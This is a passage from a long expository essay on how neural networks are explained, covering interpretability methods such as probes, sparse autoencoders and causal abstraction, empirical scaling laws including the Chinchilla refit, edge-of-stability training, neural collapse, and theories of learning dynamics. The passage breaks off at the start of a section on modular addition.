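In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. This was a statistical mistake, because a scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, many will pass.

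Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that methods for explaining networks have a similar weakness. They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read information off a network's activations. The probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Presumably the activations still carried enough information about the original words for the probe to learn the difference. Other researchers have extracted apparently meaningful features from randomised transformers, and maps of the parts of a picture that matter to an image model can look plausible even after the model's weights have been scrambled.

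The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and see whether the trained network does better. If m out of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (1 + B)

A small p means that a random network would seldom give such a good result. In the trained BERT, the probe predicted sentiment far better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than on the randomised copies. The middle layers did significantly better than the copies when the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

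The failures are weak evidence because the researchers used only 20 randomised copies. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 0.095. BERT may well represent sentiment in ways this test is too weak to detect.

Passing the test is also a very low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. Two rival explanations may both fit the trained network and fail on the randomised ones, in which case the test can't distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that researchers often ask questions that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, we can measure how much the output changes when we remove a particular attention head, but the question of whether the mechanism is located in that head may not have a single answer, because another pathway might have done the job just as well.

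They therefore want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. Once these are fixed, explanations can be scored objectively, though several may tie for best. Researchers should then report the whole range of explanations that fit, much as they report a confidence interval in a clinical trial. For the tiny XOR network, they would have to list tens of thousands of explanations.

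### The same activations, different features

Features raise a similar problem. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. If a language model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest available match in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two were similar enough. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.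 Both autoencoders in each comparison were trained on the same language model, so all the differences between them came from how the autoencoders were trained.

The features that didn't match were often easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in foreign text. Using more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

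The overlap falls as the list of features gets longer, rises with more training, and is higher for some autoencoder designs than for others. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap with smaller autoencoders of a different design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Some of the disagreement may be superficial. Two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent finding that individual features changed from one autoencoder to another, but groups of features covered much the same regions of the activations. If so, a claim about such a region is safer than a claim about a single feature in it.

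### Can any network implement any algorithm?

The intervention test for the XOR networks is a version of a more general idea called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which treat a feature as a direction in the activations, but the definition doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any map is allowed, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

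The rough reason is that a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a network's activations are different for every input. A map could use them to identify the input and calculate what the algorithm would have produced at that stage. The result would then look like something the network had computed, even though the map computed it.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but those who allow more complicated maps have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Causal abstraction therefore needs an assumption about how networks store information, which a theory of learning might one day justify. For now, linearity is a working hypothesis. Experiments such as swapping California for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it often works, but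 not that it always does.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test of explanatory faithfulness checks intermediate steps as well as outputs, so it rules out rivals that match only the outputs, as with the two ways of dropping a minus sign. It doesn't settle the XOR case, where every candidate is said to match the activations too. It also doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues' objection, because whether a step matches depends on which map is used.

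When explanations remain tied, Ayonrinde and Jaburi appeal to explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and the power to unify different facts. Simplicity is a sensible reply to the triviality argument, since a map that has to contain the whole algorithm isn't simple, though researchers still have to decide how to measure simplicity. It helps less with the tiny networks, where Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different account because it involves one more unit. Unification worked better in the dispute about shuffles, where the best account explained both teams' observations.

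The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about networks that generalise. If it is true, at least one explanation of such a network is within our reach, but there may be many.

Hu and colleagues focus more on gathering better evidence. They warn that every finding depends on how researchers measured it, then offer five principles. Researchers should treat their choice of parts (units, heads or features) as a hypothesis that could be wrong. They should show that a network uses information and doesn't merely contain it. They should find out what a part does, not just that removing it matters, and then how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, go back and choose different parts.

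The principle about use applies directly to the randomised BERT, since a probe shows only that information is present. The principle about dependence helps with redundant circuits, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on mice. Before a planned movement, activity in a region on each side of the mouse's brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Both experiments were needed to show this, and similar combinations of ablations could reveal whether two circuits in a network are alternatives or depend on each other.

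Such experiments can only distinguish between explanations that predict different results. Both XOR algorithms had passed every intervention in the test, so a researcher following the principles could not choose between them without a new kind of experiment.

Iwan Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), see less need to choose, arguing that there may be several correct ways to decompose a network, each suited to a different purpose. This view fits the autoencoders well, since someone studying how a model handles legal citations could reasonably prefer the autoencoder with a feature for them. It also fits the shuffling networks, where the matrices and the cosets were both present.

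Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply by holding the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, so their rival explanations answer the same question in incompatible ways. A pluralist can still say that uniqueness doesn't matter, as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

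In networks, though, an explanation can allow control without describing the mechanism correctly. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the network ordinarily produces its answers another way. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that the explanation was still useful for prediction and control. That may be enough for steering the model but not for repairing it.

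## What do empirical rules explain when no theory derives them?

Researchers can measure an overall quantity, such as the loss, across many training runs and look for a formula that fits, without committing to a mechanism. Robert Boyle did something similar in the seventeenth century when he found that halving the volume of air at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists later derived this from the motion of molecules. Simon and colleagues list Boyle's and Kepler's laws among many that scientists found by measurement and understood only later, and they expect scientists to come to understand rules about networks in the same order.

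Boyle's law explained changes in the pressure of a gas before anyone derived the law from a theory. If we push a piston in and the pressure doubles, the change in volume explains the change in pressure, and we can work out what would have happened had we pushed less. Woodward would accept this as an explanation because the relation holds when we intervene on the volume. The law didn't explain why pressure and volume are related this way or why the relation fails in a very dense gas, but molecular theory later explained both.

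Sandra Mitchell's account of laws suits rules of this kind. *Pragmatic Laws* (Mitchell 1997) judges a generalisation by what people can do with it, and *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (Mitchell 2000) replaces the division between laws and accidents with a set of scales. Stability is how lasting and widespread the conditions a rule depends on are. Strength runs from effects that always follow to those that are only probable. Abstraction is how much detail a rule leaves out. How widely we can apply a rule depends largely on its stability. Mendel's rule that each of a pair of genes goes into half of an organism's sperm or egg cells is less stable than the conservation of energy, because it depends on how evolution happened to go, and a few genes break it. Biologists can still use it, but they need to know more about the particular case than physicists do when they use conservation of energy.

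### A formula for the loss of a language model

The best-known rules about neural networks are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data it learned from. The usual form for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N is the number of weights (or parameters), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. Researchers fit the other five symbols, which are constants, to measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink. For instance, if α is 0.35, doubling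 the model's size reduces the model-size term by about a fifth.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, then trained a larger one called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With constants published in 2024, the formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.974 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Unlimited model size and training data would raise this only to about 16%.

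Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so Chinchilla's computing budget could also train a model four times as large on a quarter of the text. For such a model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1248 = 1.992, slightly worse than for Chinchilla. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was close to this design, and it did perform worse, scoring 60.0% against Chinchilla's 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

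The formula partly explains this result. Gopher had too little data for its size, and a smaller model with more data would have had a lower loss. (The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, as Chinchilla also used a different version of the training algorithm.) But the formula doesn't explain why a difference of 0.02 in loss corresponds to more than seven points in an exam, or why the exponents are near 0.35.

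### The Chinchilla correction

The constants in that calculation come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, who suspected a mistake in the original fit. They didn't have the original measurements, so they worked out the loss of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula.

| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
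| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss for a model like Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The program that produced the original constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its range for a quantity calculated from the exponents was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

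The two sets of constants give losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 3%, yet they recommend very different amounts of data. A formula can therefore predict a loss well and still be wrong about how the loss depends on size and data, and anyone planning a training run needs to know that dependence. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best ratio of data to model size in two other ways, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They used that ratio for Chinchilla, so the mistake did little practical harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held up under various changes to the original method. For very large budgets, of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only say that the best ratio was between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

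Based on an earlier scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended using a tenfold increase in computing to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Later researchers found that much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team left the weights that turn tokens into numbers out of their parameter count.

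### Where the curves bend

The formula adds up separate terms for size and data, so extra data should help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models in fact gain more from it. Within the range of sizes and datasets used for fitting, the Chinchilla formula was off by less than 1% on average, but its errors grew to several percent for models with far too much or too little data for their size. They proposed raising the two terms together to a power k:

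L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives back the Chinchilla formula. For runs with more parameters and more data than any used in the fit, the change reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on the team's own models, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another group's models. The interaction may not matter everywhere. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted similar formulas to the errors of models that process both images and text, and found that an interaction improved the fit too little to justify the extra constants.

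Even the meaning of E is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 1.03% and a minimum loss of about 0.22. A more complicated formula had an error of 0.82% and a minimum loss of zero. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of the text itself. On that reading, the first formula implies that code is partly unpredictable and the second implies that it isn't, yet both fit the measurements almost equally well.

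The law also depends on a model's earlier training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the more tokens a model had already been trained on, the more slowly its loss fell with data in a second round of training. The proposed formula can't hold indefinitely, because after enough initial training it would imply that new data makes the model worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that companies often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

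The rules are much weaker at predicting what a model can do, which is what people mostly care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on a given task followed no predictable scaling law, even with the training data and the text used to measure loss held fixed. Performance improved suddenly on some tasks, got worse before it got better on others, and showed no clear trend on the rest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, but also evidence that a model's abilities track its loss as long as the training data stay the same. In Mitchell's terms, the link between loss and ability depends on several conditions, and the choice of training data is one of them.

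### Training at the edge of stability

A second rule concerns the path that the weights take during training. How large a step gradient descent can safely take depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose there is only one weight and the loss is λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηλθₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If the curvature is positive, the weight approaches the minimum only when λ is less than 2/η, which keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but lands half as far away each time. At 210, the multiplier is −1.1, so each jump takes the weight farther away.

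A network has many weights, so its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives). Based on the calculation for one weight, training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually reaches this value and training continues anyway. The sharpness rises early in training. Once it crosses 2/η, the loss fluctuates but still falls in the long run, while the sharpness stays close to the threshold.

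Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues did this partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. This intervention shows that the learning rate controls where the sharpness settles.

Researchers have since explained much of why training doesn't fail. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, but in a network the curvature changes as the weights move. A simple example is the loss yx²/2 − cy, where x and y are weights and c is a small positive constant. Near x = 0, the curvature in the x direction is y. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(c − x²/2) to y. While x is small, y slowly increases. With a learning rate of 0.01, the swings in x start to grow once y passes 200, and they continue to grow until x²/2 is larger than c. Then y falls, and once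 it drops below 200 the swings shrink and the cycle can begin again. The growing swings, which could otherwise make training fail, therefore push the weights towards a flatter part of the surface.

According to Simon and colleagues, Damian and colleagues worked this out more generally in 2022 and called it self-stabilisation. It depends on the loss's third derivatives, which measure how the curvature changes with the weights. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved for one simple function that the final sharpness is just below 2/η. Later work by Cohen's team separated the path of the weights into a smooth average and the swings around it, and the resulting predictions closely matched real training runs.

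These results explain why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. Researchers have proved that it rises in networks without nonlinear functions, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The rule in this form applies to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas engineers usually use a small batch of examples, which tends to keep the sharpness lower.

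Within these limits the rule is strong, and it held for all three network designs in an experiment on small photographs. Because it holds across different designs, it can't help anyone work out what a particular network does. A sharpness of 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 is normal for networks that may have little else in common.

### Neural collapse

A third rule describes the activations of the last layer before the output in networks that sort inputs into classes. Engineers often keep training such a network after it has labelled every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that during this period the activations for examples of the same class become almost identical, so every training picture of a cat ends up close to the average for cats. The class averages spread out until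 they are all equally far apart, and the output weights for each class line up with its average.

With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. For C classes, the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, the averages are therefore about 96 degrees apart. Because the output weights point in the same directions as the averages, the network in effect gives each picture the label of the nearest average.

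Simon and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues derived this arrangement in 2021 from two common features of training, cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers, based on the probability given to the right class) and a small amount of weight decay. Pulling the classes apart lowers the loss, but weight decay penalizes doing this with ever larger numbers. Spacing the classes evenly separates them as much as possible for numbers of a given size.

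So neural collapse is no longer purely an empirical rule, at least under those conditions. The derivation explains why the last layer has this shape, whatever the classes are. A collapsed network places cats as far from dogs as from lorries, although cats look much more like dogs. The features that earlier layers use to tell these classes apart barely affect the geometry, so two networks could reach the same arrangement even if one recognised ears and the other recognised fur.

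Neural collapse doesn't explain why a network does well on new pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a network's activations could collapse on the training pictures without collapsing on the test pictures. In several settings, networks whose activations collapsed more completely on the training pictures did worse on new data.

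### Can a loss curve reveal a mechanism?

Networks with identical outputs have identical losses even if they compute those outputs differently, as the two small networks that drop minus signs do. Large models can have the same average loss but different outputs, since one could be better at Polish and the other at arithmetic. The loss can also stay nearly flat while a mechanism forms, as it did for thousands of epochs in the network that learned addition modulo 113.

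A scaling law is too coarse to show the effect of most individual mechanisms. If a model learns a skill that cuts the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by 0.0002. Even where the Chinchilla formula works well, its typical error is around 0.015, about 75 times that decrease.

The quantization model tries to connect the two levels by treating the smooth curve as the sum of many small skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns in separate pieces, which they call quanta. It learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of use falls off as a power law, with the kth most common quantum used in proportion to 1/k^(1+α). If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n quanta has a remaining loss roughly proportional to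 1/n^α.

With α = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms after the tenth add up to 0.095, and those after the hundredth to 0.00995, so learning ten times as many quanta cuts the loss to about a tenth. If the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its size, the loss falls as a power of the network's size, as in the scaling law. The model also explains how an ability can appear suddenly while the average loss declines smoothly, because the network gains that ability when it learns one particular quantum.

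If the quanta were circuits, this would link an empirical rule to mechanisms, but the evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. In language models, they found only tentative signs that the frequencies followed a power law with about the right exponent. The model also predicts the exponent for data less well. A network presumably needs a minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it, so rare quanta require much more text, and the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α). The original Chinchilla constants give 0.25, fairly close to the reported β of 0.28, but the corrected constants give 0.26, while the corrected β is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that the quantization model can predict the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for data.

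*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the quanta but derives the power law in their frequencies from a mathematical model of how data points cluster, instead of assuming it. In that model, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, not one after another.

A more serious problem is that power laws in the loss can appear without any such distribution of skills. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. Each step went to a neighbouring point, chosen with equal probability, and the transformer had to predict which one. Neither the walks nor the connections between points contained a power law, yet the loss fell as a power of both model size and data. Two-layer transformers that saw only 100 tokens at a time also reproduced several important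 results about scaling on ordinary text. A two-layer model cannot contain a circuit that spans five layers, so a similar curve for a larger model is no evidence that it contains one.

Some researchers look for the cause of the power law in the training text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the power law to two statistical properties of language. If this approach succeeds, it will explain the curve by properties of the language being learned, and networks with quite different mechanisms could still follow it.

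Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta inside language models by using the models' gradients to sort predictions into groups. A group might contain many predictions that continue a numbered list. This identifies something the model can do but not the parts that do it, so researchers would still have to trace the circuit for each group. They would also have to decide whether continuing a list of numbers and continuing a list of dates count as one quantum or two, and the predicted exponent could depend on such choices.

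## What would a general theory of learning add?

A scaling law describes how well a network will perform after training, and a circuit describes how one trained network does one task. Neither explains how gradient descent gets from random weights to that circuit. Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that would explain this process. They call it learning mechanics because training, like the systems physics studies, involves movement. The gradient pushes the weights much as a force pushes an object, until they come to rest where small changes no longer reduce the loss.

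### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simple if we imagine them infinitely large, as the ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many molecules. Quantities such as the loss and the sharpness follow simple empirical rules. Theorists have worked out how some hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, depend on each other. Networks with different designs and data often end up alike, which suggests a common cause. The empirical rules and the similarities are mostly things for a theory to explain, so the case depends heavily on the solvable networks and the infinitely large ones.

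The finished theory would have to meet seven requirements. It should start from first principles, be mathematical, and make predictions that experiments can check. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and have clearly stated limits. Simon and colleagues don't want it to describe everything, and they expect it to break down for many small or hand-crafted networks. Small networks are the only ones whose mechanisms researchers have worked out almost completely, so the theory may not apply to many of the best-understood cases.

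They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology and the study of a model's abilities and personality as its psychology. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that quantum physics alone would hardly explain cognition, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics. Yet biologists can sometimes explain a phenomenon before the level below it is understood, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with their model of the nerve impulse.

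### Networks that learn the strongest patterns first

A deep linear network has no nonlinear function, so extra layers don't let it compute anything new. They do make its training more complicated, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe this training for a network with one hidden layer.

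They divide what the network has to learn into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated. In data about living things, for example, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong mode because it affects many properties, such as having roots or legs. The difference between canaries and robins would be a weaker mode.

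For a single mode, let a be the weight leading into the hidden layer and b the weight leading out of it. The network has learned the mode when ab equals s. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny neither moves much. If they start equal, their product u = ab follows

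τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This produces an S-shaped curve. The product stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. From a small starting value u₀, it reaches s/2 in about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀).

Suppose one mode has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has learned half of the stronger mode by 1.04τ and half of the weaker one by 3.45τ. At 1.5τ it has learned 98% of the stronger mode and 2% of the weaker one, so it could tell plants from animals long before it could tell canaries from robins. This order arises because the layers' weights are multiplied together. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation would be τ dw/dt = s − w, and every mode would approach its target at the same rate.

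The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with each other. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks, too, often learn simple functions before complex ones.

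But a linear network can't compute even "exclusive or", and it can't contain a curve detector. Its modes are correlations that anyone could calculate from the data before training. The equations don't describe how real networks build features that nobody can list in advance.

### Wide networks, lazy and rich

When a layer contains very many units, theorists can describe the whole population rather than each unit. How the layer changes in training then depends on how they scale down the units' combined output. Suppose a layer has n = 10,000 units and its output has to rise by 1. If the units' total is multiplied by 1/√n, which is 0.01, the total has to rise by 100, or 0.01 per unit. If it is multiplied by 1/n, the total has to rise by 10,000, or 1 per unit.

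In the first case, which theorists call the lazy regime, the units hardly change even though the output does. In the second, called the rich regime, the units change a great deal.

The output of a lazy network stays close to a straight-line approximation throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the output for input x, θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. For example, suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 1, and its output is α(w² − 1), with a target of 1. The approximation is 2α(w − 1). With α = 100, it gives a final weight of 1.005, which is almost exactly right. With α = 0.1, it gives 6, but the true answer is about 3.3, because the slope changes as the weight moves.

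In the lazy regime, a training step on one input x′ changes the output for another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This quantity, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the same weights matter to both inputs. It stays the same throughout training, so a photograph labelled "cat" raises the score for "cat" on other photographs by amounts that were fixed before training began. Training therefore becomes a form of linear regression, and theorists can predict quite accurately how well the network will do on new data.

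This convenience makes the lazy regime much less useful for studying mechanisms. The activations of the hidden units barely change during training, so a lazy network can't develop a curve detector that wasn't already present in its random starting weights. Theories of the lazy regime also tend to overestimate how many examples real networks need. The regime may still be relevant, though, since there is some evidence that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning.

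Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the structure behind its data.

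The rich regime is more realistic but harder to solve. Theorists have results for special cases, such as data in which only a few directions matter, but no general framework. Many hope that a finite network approximates an infinite one, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it.

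This work has already had a practical result. The best learning rate usually shrinks as engineers widen a network, but under a scheme called Maximal Update Parameterization it stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find a good rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Here theory explains part of how networks train, but it doesn't explain any particular mechanism.

### Doubts about the theory

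An obvious objection is that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's successes are recent, that the field is now much larger and can check ideas by experiment, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they are equally consistent with a theory taking another fifty years. Simon and colleagues also address the objection that solvable networks are nothing like language models, arguing that a theory of one part, such as the learning rate, can be useful without a theory of the whole.

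*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical review of their work, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. According to the reviewer, learning mechanics has mostly explained findings that were already known, and engineers who work on language models say it hasn't helped them. The rules for scaling the learning rate are an exception, but one could also find them by experiment or with a toy model. The reviewer also sees no hope of using learning mechanics to understand the algorithm inside any particular network.

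Other critics think the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues say it needs both. One commenter on the review argued that if such sophisticated theory is hard to relate to the best language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can fit randomly labelled examples, so any account of generalisation already had to refer to what the network is trained to learn. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice.

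*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by someone who works in the field, also reports finding no satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate its author knows is the single-index model, in which the right answer depends on one direction in the input:

y = g(w · x)

The vector w specifies the direction, and g is a nonlinear function. Researchers have learned from such models how the choice of g affects how hard it is to find w. But sentences about capitals have much more structure. To explain why a language model has general machinery for looking up capitals, a theory would need to describe how facts about countries are arranged in text.

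### Deriving the induction head

Simon and colleagues hope that a general theory of learning will explain how mechanisms form. Induction heads and the waves used in modular addition are good tests of this, because researchers found both by looking inside trained networks and later tried to derive them.

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "Lake Geneva" and later "Lake", the head predicts "Geneva". This takes attention heads in two layers. At "Geneva", a head in the earlier layer attends to the previous word and copies the information that it was "Lake". At the second "Lake", a head in the later layer attends to "Geneva", because that position carries this information, and raises the score of "Geneva" as the next word. The same two heads can handle pairs of words that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that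 induction heads form at about the time the loss drops sharply and the model gets better at using earlier parts of a text.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived part of this process. Their network reads a list of items, each followed by a label, and then must supply the label for one of the items. If 100 numbers represent each item, their simplified transformer has 280,000 weights. They prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is.

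The proof relies on symmetry. The items are random lists of numbers in which no direction is special, so rotating them all together doesn't change the distribution of the data. The average gradient therefore can't favor any direction, and if the weights also start at zero, nothing else can either.

Only three of the 19 quantities grew large in experiments. One makes each label attend to its item, a second makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches it, and a third copies that label to the output. Together they make up an induction head, which formed slightly sooner when the researchers held the other 16 quantities at zero. The researchers proved that when only these three can change, they always emerge in the same order, and the time required grows with the square of the context length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn.

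This partly explains why gradient descent builds an induction head. However, the researchers identified the three quantities that matter through experiments rather than from the proof. They also assumed that every step uses the average over all possible data, and they constructed the data so that each item's position has a fixed relationship to its label's position. They designed the simplified transformer after inspecting an ordinary one that had learned the same kind of task, so they knew what to look for.

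Other derivations make different simplifications. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that three steps of gradient descent can produce an induction head if each step adjusts a different set of weights. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that a generalised induction head forms on sequences in which each symbol depends on a few earlier ones, but leaves open whether this holds with the standard components of practical transformers. In *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), a two-layer transformer partly learns to predict from the last few symbols, stops improving for a while, then develops an induction head and converges.

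*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that when the heads form in real language models depends on the context size, the number of texts in each training step, and how often pairs of words repeat. With larger contexts, the heads form after more tokens but fewer steps. Under the rule from the simplified transformer, longer contexts require more steps. The two probably differ because a longer list in the artificial task adds wrong answers to choose from, while a longer text also gives a language model more to learn from at each step.

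### Deriving the waves in modular addition

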